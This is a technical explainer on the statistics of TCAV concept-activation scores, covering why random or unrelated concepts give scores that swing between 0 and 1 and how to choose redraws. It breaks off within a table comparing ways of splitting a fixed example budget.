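# Telling a real concept effect from noise in sign-based concept scores

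## What a signed concept score measures

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, is a method for finding out whether a trained neural network relies on a property that people have a word for. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, using the example of whether an image classifier's prediction of "zebra" depends on stripes. The analyst supplies pictures of striped things, and the method turns them into a direction inside the network. The score is the share, from 0 to 1, of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's output for "zebra".

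A high score suggests that stripes count towards "zebra". But concepts unrelated to the class often score above or below the roughly one half that many users expect, and the same analysis, run twice on the same network, can give a value near 1 and then a value near 0. Telling a real concept effect from this noise takes repeated runs, controls and a suitable test, all of which depend on what exactly the score counts.

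### From activations to a score

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, called its activations, which the next layer takes as input. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Martin, 2019), a Cambridge dissertation on making TCAV more stable, reports that mixed9, a late layer in the widely used image classifier Inception v3, produces 131,072 numbers for every picture. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, each picture is a point in a 131,072-dimensional space. The network finally outputs one raw number per class, called a logit, and converts it into a probability.

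Nudging a single activation makes the zebra logit rise or fall at some rate. The gradient is the list of these rates, one for each activation. It usually differs from picture to picture because most networks respond differently at different points in activation space.

TCAV starts with two sets of inputs. The concept set contains examples of the concept, such as 50 photographs of striped things, and the reference set contains randomly chosen photographs. The analyst runs both sets through the network up to the chosen layer and fits a linear classifier, which separates the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The separation is rarely perfect. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual accuracy of these classifiers at 80 to 95 per cent.

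The next step keeps only the boundary's orientation. The concept vector $v$, also known as a concept activation vector (CAV), is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing to the side of the concept set.

Last comes the sensitivity. For an input $x$ with activations $f(x)$, and with $h_k$ for the part of the network that leads from the layer to the logit of class $k$, the sensitivity is the dot product of gradient and concept vector:

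$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the sensitivity, which is the rate at which the logit changes as the activations start to move along $v$. This initial rate can differ from the effect of a larger move. When Martin pushed the activations of 150 zebra photographs further and further along a "striped" vector, the zebra probability rose for most of them, but for some it dipped briefly before it rose.

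The signed score, which Kim and colleagues call the TCAV score, is the fraction of the class's inputs $X_k$ with positive sensitivity:

$$\text{score} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

In Martin's experiment 146 of the 150 zebra photographs had positive sensitivity, which gives a score of 0.97.

The formula uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so an input whose logit would rise sharply counts as much as one whose logit would barely rise. For the same reason, the score depends on the direction of the concept vector but not on its length. Kim and colleagues noted that one could use the magnitudes instead, and the software library Captum offers both versions. The signed version remains the standard, and its appeal is that "97 per cent of zebra pictures" is easier to understand than an average rate of change in the logit.

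### Five inputs by hand

As a small example, the table below lists the gradients for five inputs of one class in a layer with only two activations. The concept vector is (0.8, 0.6). For input A the gradient is (2, 1), so the sensitivity is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2. The last column gives the sensitivities for a second vector, (0.6, 0.8), which is about 16 degrees from the first.

| Input | Gradient | Sensitivity along (0.8, 0.6) | Sensitivity along (0.6, 0.8) |
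|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| B | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| C | (−1, 2) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| D | (−2, −1) | −2.2 | −2.0 |
| E | (4, −5) | 0.2 | −1.6 |
| **Score** | | **4/5 = 0.8** | **2/5 = 0.4** |

With the original vector, four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.8. Tilting the vector changes the signs of B and E and lowers the score to 0.4, even though the network and the five inputs are the same. An analyst who saw only the 0.8 would probably report that the concept favours the class, and one who saw only the 0.4 would report a weak tendency the other way.

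The average sensitivity, by comparison, moves from 0.16 to −0.16, and both values are small next to individual values of 2 and more. B and E had sensitivities just above zero, so a modest turn of the vector made them negative.

### How people read the number

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) give the usual interpretation, in which values near 1, 0.5 and 0 indicate a predominantly positive, neutral and negative influence of the concept. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, interpret the scale similarly but take a low score as a sign of a strong negative effect. A low score doesn't show that the effect is strong, because even a score of 0 means only that no input had positive sensitivity, and all the sensitivities could be tiny.

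An input with a sensitivity of exactly zero counts as not positive, so it is grouped with the negative ones. If the zebra logit did not react to a direction for any picture, the score would be 0, not 0.5. Martin found a score of 0 for "banded" textures and the zebra class at mixed9, and took it to mean that the concept was minimally predictive. Under the usual interpretation, it would mean that banding lowers the zebra output. The score alone can't show which interpretation is right, but sensitivities of exactly zero should be rare when the vector comes from noisy data, which favours the usual one.

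A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous. The concept can sharply raise the output for half the inputs in a class and sharply lower it for the rest, or all the sensitivities can be near zero and happen to split evenly between positive and negative. It makes sense to call the concept neutral only in the second case.

Still, people have come to expect a score of one half from a concept that has no effect. In the original significance test of Kim and colleagues, this score is the null hypothesis. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023), which presents a method for finding concepts automatically in image patches, also assumes a score of one half for sets of random patches. Its explanation is that such a concept affects the prediction positively for half of the images in the class and negatively for the other half.

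### The average and the single score

That explanation conflates two quantities that behave differently, the signed score from a single concept vector and the multi-run score, which is the average signed score over several redraws. Each redraw repeats the analysis with freshly sampled data, producing a new vector and a new score. If the two vectors in the table came from two redraws, the multi-run score would be 0.6.

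A concept set of random images scores one half on average if it comes from the same pool as the reference set and has the same size. Either set could then equally well have been labeled "concept". Swapping the labels reverses the vector, which changes the sign of every sensitivity and turns a score of $s$ into $1 - s$, ignoring sensitivities of exactly zero. For example, reversing the original vector in the table turns 0.8 into 0.2. Scores of $s$ and $1 - s$ are therefore equally likely, so the average is one half.

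Under this argument, a single score can still be far from one half. Scores of 0.02 and 0.98 average 0.5, just as scores of 0.49 and 0.51 do. Martin's figures are consistent with this. Vectors from random images gave an average score of 0.51 for the zebra class at a middle layer, while the spread of such scores seemed to grow towards the end of the network.

An average concept score can be far from the individual scores behind it. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) tested the concept "necktie" on a network that sorts photographs of celebrities into blond and non-blond. At one late layer, 30 concept vectors gave the non-blond class an average score of 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.507. Scores between 0 and 1 can spread that widely only if practically all of them are close to 0 or 1. Sixteen scores of 1 and fourteen scores of 0 reproduce both figures. So the average of about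 one half describes none of the runs, because in each of them the concept seemed to push the whole class either up or down.

Neckties are a related concept in that network. Over 99 per cent of the blond people in the photographs wear none, which gives the network a shortcut to learn, and at the layer just after this one the score was 1 in every run. An average near one half therefore doesn't prove that a concept has no effect. The same caution applies to Martin's zebra example. The 146 out of 150 came from one "striped" vector at mixed9, but over 100 combinations of reference set and data split, scores for the same concept, class and layer averaged 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.28.

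It is as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat noise as a real effect. Kim and colleagues got a high score for the concept "dotted" on zebras in one layer, and discarded it only because it failed their significance test. With a single run, they could not have known the score was noise.

### What "unrelated" means

A concept is unrelated to a class if the network's output for the class does not depend on whether the concept is present in the input. Two different cases fit this definition, and researchers often treat them as one.

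A random concept is a concept set whose members have nothing in common, such as 50 photographs drawn at random from a large collection. The set represents no concept, so the class can't depend on one. Kim and colleagues warned that a randomly chosen set of images still produces a vector. When Martin trained classifiers to separate one set of random images from another, they learned nothing meaningful. The direction of such a vector depends on which images happen to be drawn, and the next draw will give a different direction.

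A coherent unrelated concept is a real property, such as a colour or a texture, that the network may well represent but does not use for the class in question. Its concept vector has a stable direction, but the class output does not respond to changes along it.

It is hard to confirm that one has found such a concept because the evidence has to come from somewhere other than the score. Kim and colleagues wrote captions into pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, trained networks on them, and then tested the networks on pictures without captions. If accuracy holds up, the network can't have needed the captions. For cabs, they concluded that the networks relied more on the image than on the caption. Nicolson and colleagues generated a dataset of pictures, Elements, in which the experimenter sets the colour, shape, texture and other properties of every object and decides which of them define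 a class. This controls which properties a network needs to use, but a trained network may still use something else that correlates with them.

Schnoor and colleagues use a mathematical stand-in called the neutral concept. For a given input, its sensitivity averages exactly zero over repeated draws of the concept vector, and any single value is noise around that zero. Random concepts meet this condition by the same symmetry that gives them an average score of one half. Coherent unrelated concepts may not, because their photographs may differ from random ones in more than the intended concept. For example, if photographs of striped things also tend to be close-ups, the vector will point partly towards close-ups, and the class may be sensitive to those. One half is therefore a plausible average score for a coherent unrelated concept, but it is not guaranteed.

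### Where chance comes in

Five things can differ between two runs of what looks like the same analysis:

- **The reference set.** Another random sample of photographs gives another boundary and another concept vector.
- **The concept set.** Other photographs could have stood for "striped". Even with a fixed collection, the analyst may hold some back to check the classifier; Martin trained on 34 of 50.
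- **The fitting of the classifier.** Some fitting procedures use random numbers themselves, so that the same data can yield different vectors.
- **The evaluated inputs.** The 150 zebra photographs are a sample of all the zebra photographs there could be.
- **The training of the model.** A network with the same design, trained again from another random start, has different activations and gradients.

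Studies differ in what they let vary. Wenkmann and Garreau hold the model and the concept set fixed and redraw the reference set, reasoning that labelled concept examples take effort to collect (a typical concept in one popular collection has about 50) while random images take almost none. Schnoor and colleagues also treat the model as fixed in their theory, but let both the concept set and the reference set vary. Standard deviations from the two kinds of study are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same concept, class and layer.

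## Why unrelated concepts give scores that swing between 0 and 1

Scores for unrelated concepts can vary widely because the signs of the sensitivities for different images are not independent. Suppose stripes had nothing to do with a network's zebra output, and an analyst scored 150 zebra photographs. Each photograph would have an even chance of a positive sensitivity. If the signs were independent, the score would behave like the share of heads in 150 coin tosses, which falls between 0.42 and 0.58 about 95 per cent of the time. Without independence, it can fall much further outside that range.

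In each redraw, the analyst fits one concept vector and uses it for the whole class. By chance, this vector may point partly towards, say, grassy backgrounds. If a step in that direction raises the zebra logit for one photograph, it will probably do so for most of the others, and the score jumps towards 1. The next vector may point away from grass and push the score towards 0. Schnoor and colleagues therefore warn against treating the inputs as independent when estimating the uncertainty of a class score.

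### The variance of a signed score

The size of the swings depends on how closely the sensitivities of different inputs move together over redraws. Our own derivation, below, applies a standard result about normal distributions to the definition of the score.

Take $m$ inputs with sensitivities $S_1, \dots, S_m$, and let $B_i$ be 1 if $S_i$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The score $T$ is the average of the $B_i$. The variance of an average equals the average of all pairwise covariances, including the covariance of each term with itself:

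$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathrm{Cov}(B_i, B_j)$$

Now suppose the concept vector is random, with a vector and its reverse equally likely. Each $B_i$ then averages one half, so the covariance of two signs depends only on the probability that both sensitivities are positive.

Each sensitivity is the dot product of the random concept vector with a fixed gradient, so the sensitivities are jointly normal if the vector is normally distributed. Normality is a reasonable approximation for a vector computed from averages over many examples. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the approximation also holds for vectors from logistic regression, a common linear classifier, when the reference set is large.

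For two normal variables with mean zero and correlation $r$, the probability that both are positive is

$$P(S_i > 0,\; S_j > 0) = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{2\pi}$$

This is Sheppard's formula, which *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026) states in the same form. According to *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010), Stieltjes proposed it before Sheppard.

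*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gives a short geometric proof. Two standard normal variables with correlation $r$ behave like the dot products of one random arrow in the plane with two fixed arrows at an angle of $\arccos(r)$ to each other. The signs differ exactly when the line perpendicular to the random arrow separates the two fixed ones. Every direction of that line is equally likely, so this happens with probability $\arccos(r)/\pi$. Otherwise the signs agree, and both are positive in half of those cases, which gives the formula.

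Subtracting $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12$ leaves a covariance of $\arcsin(r)/(2\pi)$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\arcsin(r_{ij})}{2\pi}$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between the sensitivities of inputs $i$ and $j$ over redraws. An input correlates perfectly with itself, which contributes 1/4. If every other pair has the same correlation $r$, the sum simplifies to

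$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = \frac{1}{4m} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)\frac{\arcsin(r)}{2\pi}$$

The first term is the coin-toss variance, which shrinks as the analyst adds inputs. If the inputs are independent, it is the only term, and 100 inputs give a standard deviation of 0.05. The second term remains no matter how many zebra photographs the analyst uses.

### How wide the swings are

The table shows what remains for a very large number of inputs. The last column follows from writing each sensitivity as the sum of a part shared by all inputs and a part specific to each input. With many inputs, the specific parts average out and the score becomes $\Phi\big(\sqrt{r/(1-r)}\,Z\big)$, where $Z$ is the shared part, a standard normal variable, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that such a variable falls below $z$.

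| Correlation between sensitivities | Standard deviation of the score | Independent inputs with the same standard deviation | Scores below 0.05 or above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 16 | almost none |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 3 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 1.4 | 58% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 100% |

Even with a correlation of 0.1, thousands of photographs are no more informative than 16 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, so a random concept is as likely to score between 0.9 and 1 as between 0.45 and 0.55. At higher correlations, scores cluster near 0 and 1, and scores near 0.5 are the least common. Schnoor and colleagues describe the same family of distributions, the probit-normal, for a smoothed version of the score.

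An error bar that assumes independent inputs can therefore be far too narrow. Under that assumption, a score of 0.7 from 100 inputs is four standard deviations above one half, which looks like strong evidence of a real effect. If the sensitivities correlate at 0.5, the same score is only 0.7 standard deviations above one half, and a random concept would often produce it.

The formula can also be used to estimate the correlation from an observed standard deviation. If Martin's "striped" vectors had been pure noise, a correlation of about 0.47 would have produced the standard deviation of 0.28 in the zebra scores. In the necktie experiment of Aslam and colleagues, one late layer of the network DenseNet-121 gave an average of 0.521 and a standard deviation of 0.401, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.85 on the same assumption. These are only rough estimates because neither concept is truly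 random, but they suggest that the lower rows of the table are realistic.

### Where the correlation comes from

If the random vector is equally likely to point in any direction, the correlation between two inputs' sensitivities is the cosine of the angle between their gradients. When the two inputs' logits respond to the same activations in the same way, their gradients point in similar directions, so their sensitivities nearly always have the same sign.

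In the first section's table, the gradients of B and E are about 6 degrees apart, so a random vector gives them the same sign in 96 per cent of redraws. The gradients of A and D point in exactly opposite directions, so a random vector always gives them opposite signs. Taking all the pairs into account gives the score a standard deviation of 0.12, less than the 0.22 for five independent inputs. About 93 per cent of random vectors would give this class a score of 0.4 or 0.6.

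A class therefore has a steady score for random concepts if the gradients of its inputs point in opposite directions. The spreads measured in practice are wide, which suggests that gradients within a class more often point in similar directions. This is plausible because the inputs all have to produce the same label.

Real concept vectors are not equally noisy in all directions. For the difference-of-means vector, which is the mean activation of the concept set minus that of the reference set, Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance as

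$$\mathrm{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_1}{n_1} + \frac{\Sigma_2}{n_2}$$

where $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the covariances of the activations of reference and concept inputs, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two sets. The vector is noisiest along the directions in which the photographs themselves vary most.

Unequal noise across the vector's coordinates can make the signs tend to agree for inputs that seem to have little in common. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so a vector with equal noise in both coordinates would give them unrelated signs. If the first coordinate has nine times the variance of the second, the correlation between the two gradients' dot products with the vector becomes (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8, because both logits respond in the same way to the first activation, where most of the noise is.

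### When the rest of the network is linear

The correlation reaches 1 when the part of the network after the chosen layer is an affine head, which computes only a weighted sum plus a constant. For activations $a$, the logit is $h_k(a) = w_k \cdot a + b_k$, with the same weights $w_k$ and constant $b_k$ for every input. The gradient is therefore always $w_k$, so every input has the same sensitivity, $w_k \cdot v$. The score is exactly 1 if this sensitivity is positive and 0 otherwise. Aslam and colleagues state this as a theorem and use it to compute scores faster, since a single dot product replaces the gradients for all the inputs.

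For a random concept, the score at such a layer is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its variance is therefore 1/4, the largest possible for a quantity between 0 and 1. Scoring more zebra photographs doesn't reduce this variance, because every photograph gives the same sign for a given concept.

Affine heads are common. The image classifiers ResNet, Inception and DenseNet average the activations over the picture near the end and then take weighted sums to get the logits, so the head is affine from the averaging layer onwards. The language model RoBERTa has a nonlinear step in its classification head, so the theorem applies only after that step.

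Averaging is a weighted sum, so the theorem can hold one layer earlier too. This explains the split in the necktie scores that averaged 0.533. They came from the Inception layer directly before the averaging, where every score must be 0 or 1. In ResNet-50, the corresponding layer gave an average of 0.967 and a standard deviation of 0.183, which matches 29 scores of 1 and one 0. DenseNet-121 has a nonlinear step before its averaging, and its scores had an average of 0.452 and a standard deviation of 0.340. Thirty scores of only 0 and 1 with that average would have a standard deviation of 0.51, so some of the scores must have been between 0 and 1.

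In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) made this observation before the theorem appeared. They proposed a variant of the score that subtracts 0.5, so that the neutral value is 0, and noted that any fixed concept vector then scores either −0.5 or 0.5 if the head is linear. In their experiments, the size of the scores grew steadily with each layer towards the output, which they attributed to the rest of the network becoming closer to linear. Martin's impression that random scores spread more widely towards the end of the network fits this explanation.

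The theorem is about the logit, but Pfau and colleagues measured changes in the class probability. A class's probability rises only if its logit rises faster than the average of all the logits, weighted by the classes' current probabilities. These weights differ between inputs, so with three or more classes, a step along the same vector can raise the zebra probability for one photograph and lower it for another. With two classes, the sign of the change is the same for all inputs.

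An extreme score near the output is therefore weak evidence of a strong effect. At an affine head, a random concept has an even chance of scoring 1.0, which is usually read as a strong effect.

### Why more reference examples may not help

Since a noisy vector causes the swings, a larger reference set looks like the obvious remedy. It does make the vector more precise. Wenkmann and Garreau consider a fixed concept set and a growing number $N$ of reference examples. Under mild conditions, they prove for logistic regression that

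$$\sqrt{N}\,(v_N - v_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

where $v_N$ is the vector from $N$ reference examples, $v_\infty$ is the vector it settles on, and $\Sigma$ is a fixed covariance matrix. In other words, the random error is approximately normal and its variance falls as $1/N$, so ten times as many reference examples cut it to a tenth. The variance of each sensitivity falls at the same rate.

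They then computed 50 vectors at each of several values of $N$ between 10 and 300, and repeated this ten times for images, text and tables. The variance of the vectors fell roughly as predicted. The variance of the scores fell at first but then levelled off in many settings.

One explanation is that some inputs have a sensitivity at or near zero. A tiny change in the concept vector can flip the sign of these sensitivities, and they tend to flip together because the inputs share the same vector. The other inputs keep their signs and add almost no variance to the score.

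The formula for random vectors gives a rough size for this effect. Suppose a fifth of the inputs are borderline and their sensitivities correlate at 0.9. The score over those inputs alone has a standard deviation of 0.42, so they add variation with a standard deviation of a fifth of that, or 0.08, to the whole score. With an unrelated concept, all the inputs can be borderline, and at the same correlation the whole score would have a standard deviation of 0.42.

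The measurements only partly support this explanation. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted curves of the form $a/N + b$ to their results, where $b$ is the variance that would remain with unlimited reference examples. The table gives the fits for two ways of computing the vector, in a middle layer of ResNet-50 and in a layer of BERT, a language model.

| Network and type of vector | Variance of the vector | Variance of the score | Remaining standard deviation of the score |
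|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.0999 | 0.0396/N + 0.00134 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-50, difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.0106 | 0.0429/N + 0.00033 | 0.02 |
| BERT, logistic regression | 4.27/N + 0.0958 | 0.329/N + 0.0226 | 0.15 |
| BERT, difference of means | 3.27/N + almost 0 | 0.449/N + almost 0 | almost 0 |

With logistic regression, the variance of the vector also levelled off, although under the theorem it should go to zero. With the difference of means in BERT, the vector kept improving and the plateau in the score disappeared. So part of the apparent effect of borderline inputs may come from vectors that had stopped improving. Borderline inputs probably still matter, because at a later ResNet-50 layer the fitted curve for the score levelled off at a standard deviation of about 0.01, even though the difference-of-means vector had almost no remaining variance.

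Schnoor and colleagues also found that the variance of the class score generally fell more slowly than the variance of the vector, which fell approximately as $1/N$. They tested ten attributes on ten classes of birds, drawing 250 vectors for each setting from 40, 160 or 400 examples.

### Zero and non-zero effects

A simple model from the same paper shows when more data helps. For one input, it treats the sensitivity as a normal variable with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$. Here $\mu$ is the true effect, $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise, and $N$ is the number of examples behind the vector. The probability of a positive sign is

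$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

and the variance of the sign, counted as 1 or 0, is $p(1-p)$.

If the true effect is zero, $p$ is one half for every $N$, and the variance stays at 1/4. More data brings the sensitivity closer to zero, but it remains equally likely to be positive or negative. If the true effect isn't zero, $p$ approaches 1 (for a positive effect) or 0 (for a negative one) as $N$ grows, so the variance approaches 0.

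The table shows the standard deviation of a single sign under this model.

| True effect relative to noise (μ/σ) | N = 100 | N = 400 | N = 10,000 | N = 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.15 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The model describes one input, while a class score averages over many. If all the inputs have the same $p$, the variance of the class score is at most $p(1-p)$. It reaches this maximum when all the signs flip together, as they do at an affine head. The variance is lower when the signs are less correlated, but at zero effect it still doesn't shrink as $N$ grows.

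Relevant concepts look stable because their sensitivities are far enough from zero that noise leaves most signs unchanged, while irrelevant concepts look unstable because noise determines every sign. This supports Kim and colleagues' expectation that a meaningful concept should give consistent scores across runs. The two proposed remedies, averaging over several vectors and replacing the hard sign with a smooth function, are meant to address the effect of noise on the signs.

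### Plateaus that end and plateaus that do not

An unstable score does not prove that the effect is zero. In the second row of the table, a small but real effect looks almost the same as no effect up to 400 examples, and becomes clear only after tens of thousands. The required number grows with the square of $\sigma/\mu$, so an effect one tenth as large needs a hundred times as many examples. The experiments of Wenkmann and Garreau stopped at 300 reference examples, so a curve that is flat up to that point could still start to fall at 3,000.

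With a fixed concept set, most such plateaus should eventually end, because the vector settles on a particular direction and the gradient of a given zebra photograph is unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to it. An input whose gradient is zero has a sensitivity of zero for every vector, so it always counts as not positive and adds no variance.

For a random concept, the plateau is permanent if the analyst redraws both the concept set and the reference set, because the vector then has no true direction to converge to. Larger sets make the vector shorter, but the signs depend only on its direction, which stays just as random. In the variance formula, the correlations $r_{ij}$ do not change when all the noise shrinks by the same factor, so the spread of the scores does not change either.

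The result is very different when only the reference set is redrawn, which is the usual procedure. Nicolson and colleagues, for example, typically compute 30 vectors from one concept set and 30 different reference sets. Suppose the concept set is 50 random photographs. As the reference set grows, the difference-of-means vector settles on the difference between the average of these 50 photographs and the average of the whole pool. This difference is due to chance in which 50 photographs were chosen, but it stays the same in every redraw of the reference set. Schnoor and colleagues show that in this case the covariance of the vector, counting the randomness in the choice of concept examples, approaches $\Sigma_2/n_2$ instead of zero.

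Such an accident can look reliable. By Sheppard's formula, two runs at an affine head that use the same 50 random concept photographs but redraw the reference set agree on the score 67 per cent of the time if each reference set also has 50 photographs. Agreement rises to 86 per cent with 500 reference photographs and 96 per cent with 5,000. The analyst would then see nearly every run give a score of 1, or nearly every run give a score of 0, even though the concept photographs were chosen at random.

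## Redrawing the concept vector

A small spread between runs is reassuring only about the ingredients that changed, so the analyst has to decide in advance which ones to draw again. The procedure itself is short:

1. Run all available concept examples and possible reference examples through the network once, and store their activations at the chosen layer.
2. Run the class's inputs through the network once, and store the gradient for each.
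3. Draw a concept set and a reference set, and fit a concept vector.
4. Take the dot product of the vector with every stored gradient, and record the share of positive results.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and keep every score as well as the average.

Neither the activations nor the gradients depend on the concept vector, so the network doesn't need to be run again after step 2. For 150 zebra photographs at the Inception layer with 131,072 activations, the gradients are about 20 million numbers, which easily fit in a laptop's memory. Hundreds of redraws are practical, particularly with the difference-of-means vector, which requires only two averages.

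### Which ingredient to redraw

| What changes between runs | What the spread reflects | What the spread leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set | Which random examples came up | Which concept examples the analyst had; the choice of reference pool |
| Concept set | Which concept examples came up | Flaws that all the concept examples share |
| Classifier seed | Randomness in the fitting procedure | All sampling of data |
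| Evaluated inputs | Which members of the class the analyst scored | Noise in the concept vector |

None of these redraws covers the training of the network, which would take new networks to examine.

If only the reference set changes, as in the usual procedure of Kim and colleagues, the spread measures only how much the score depends on which random photographs are drawn. The photographs of striped things and the pool of random photographs both stay fixed. In a skin cancer example, Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of negative examples can substantially change what a concept vector means, which thirty draws from the same pool would not reveal.

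*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) is an exception because it drew both sets anew in each of its 20 runs per concept. For one group of concepts, experts had marked the property in 142 to 448 images per concept, and each run used 60 of them. Two sets of 60 from the smallest pool share about 25 images on average, so even here the runs overlap and the spread is somewhat too small.

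Most analysts have only about 50 concept examples and can't draw a new set each time. They have three substitutes:

- **Bootstrap.** Draw 50 photographs from the 50 with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. About 32 different photographs appear in a typical draw. For the difference-of-means vector, this reproduces almost exactly the variance that new sets of 50 would give.
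- **Separate parts.** Two halves of 25 give independent runs, but the concept set then contributes twice as much variance to each vector as it would with all 50.
- **Repeated subsets.** Draw, say, 34 of the 50 without replacement each time. Any two subsets share about 23 photographs, and the concept set contributes only 57 per cent of the standard deviation that entirely new sets of 34 would.

The bootstrap is usually the best of these. If the analyst also measures the classifier's accuracy, the test photographs should be set aside before resampling, because otherwise copies of one photograph can land in both the training and the test data. The bootstrap also can't correct a skew in the original sample, so if the 50 photographs happen to have too many grassy backgrounds, most of the bootstrap samples will too.

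Wenkmann and Garreau tested how much the number of concept examples matters by drawing subsets of different sizes from the same collection. Larger subsets gave steadier vectors and sensitivities, while the scores improved less smoothly. Wenkmann and Garreau also point out that a larger set can still represent the concept badly. For example, if every photograph of stripes is a close-up, no method of resampling the photographs will reveal the problem.

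The classifier seed matters least. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted vectors with different seeds for a small network that predicts income, and got nearly identical curves for the variance of the vectors, the sensitivities and the scores. An analyst who changed only the seed would in effect report the same run repeatedly. The difference-of-means vector doesn't use a seed.

Resampling the evaluated inputs takes almost no computation because their signs are already known, but it doesn't measure how much the score varies between concept vectors. If a run scores 1 at an affine head, every resample of the zebra photographs also scores 1. The score then looks certain, even though the next concept vector may give 0. Resampling inputs is still worthwhile for small classes. The Captum tutorial scores only three sentences at a time, so its scores can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

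A sensible default is to redraw the reference set and bootstrap the concept set together, then repeat the analysis with the concept set fixed. If the spread is much smaller the second time, the concept examples are the main source of noise, and more random photographs will not help much.

### How many redraws people use

Kim and colleagues typically made 500 runs, but few later users make that many. Nicolson and colleagues normally use 30 vectors per concept, as do Aslam and colleagues.

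Software gives little guidance on how many runs to use. In the documentation for Kim and colleagues' TCAV code, the example call sets the number of random experiments to two. In Captum, the analyst lists pairs of concept and reference sets, and each pair is one run. The tutorial lists five pairs, which compare the same positive adjectives with different sets of neutral text. A newer function, PyTorch Concepts' `torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score`, computes the score but doesn't run the significance test, which is in an example script.

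The table compares these numbers. The last column gives the standard error (the typical error of the average score) in the worst case, when scores of 0 and 1 are equally likely. It equals 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of redraws.

| Source | Redraws | Worst-case standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, paper | typically 500 | 0.02 |
| Schnoor and colleagues, bird experiment | 250 | 0.03 |
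| Wenkmann and Garreau, per setting | 50 | 0.07 |
| Nicolson and colleagues; Aslam and colleagues | 30 | 0.09 |
| *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* | 20 | 0.11 |
| Captum, tutorial | 5 | 0.22 |
| Kim and colleagues, example call | 2 | 0.35 |

Two redraws are enough to check that the code runs, but too few to judge a concept. At an affine head, two runs with a random concept agree half the time, even if the analyst redraws both sets. Five runs all agree 6 per cent of the time, and ten runs all agree 0.2 per cent of the time. With 30 runs, the analyst can usually see whether the scores form one cluster, two clusters or a broad band. Going from 30 to 500 mostly makes the average more precise.

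### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose an analyst has 2,000 random photographs. The analyst could put them all into one large reference set, or split them into 20 sets of 100 and report the multi-run score. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting them, because the average of $s$ independent scores has $1/s$ of the variance of a single score, while the variance of a single score often stops falling as the reference set grows.

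They tested this on images, dividing 2,000 random examples into $s$ equal sets. For each $s$, they computed the multi-run score ten times and calculated its variance, then repeated the whole experiment ten times. The variance fell as $s$ increased. Doubling the number of runs made the computation take about 1.5 times as long. For people who need the vector itself, for instance to steer a model, they instead recommend using one large reference set and the difference of means.

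The claim that larger reference sets often fail to steady the score rests on a broad set of experiments:

- **Images:** texture concepts such as "striped" in several image classifiers.
- **Tables:** the concepts "male" and "female" in a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000.
- **Text:** groups of positive, negative and neutral adjectives in language models applied to film reviews.
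- **Images with text:** texture concepts in vision-language models such as CLIP, where the similarity between a zebra picture and the words "a photo of a zebra" took the place of the logit.

For each setting they drew the reference sets with replacement from a pool of between 1,000 examples (images) and 50,000 (text).

Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting has a cost which the $1/s$ rule leaves out. Each run has fewer examples, so its vector is noisier and more likely to give the wrong sign. In their model for a single input, $N$ examples divided into $s$ runs of $n = N/s$ give a multi-run score with

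$$\text{mean} = p = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{p(1-p)}{s}$$

where $\mu$ is the true effect and $\sigma$ sets the noise, as before. The mean depends on $n$, the size of each run. As $n$ shrinks, the mean moves towards 0.5 for any effect other than zero.

The next table gives the results of these formulas for 2,000 examples and a modest positive effect, $\mu/\sigma = 0.05$. The figures apply to the whole class when the head is affine.

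| Runs | Examples per run | Mean of the multi-run score | Its standard deviation | Standard deviation if the effect were zero | Distance of the mean from 0.5, in units of the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 400 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 1.5 |
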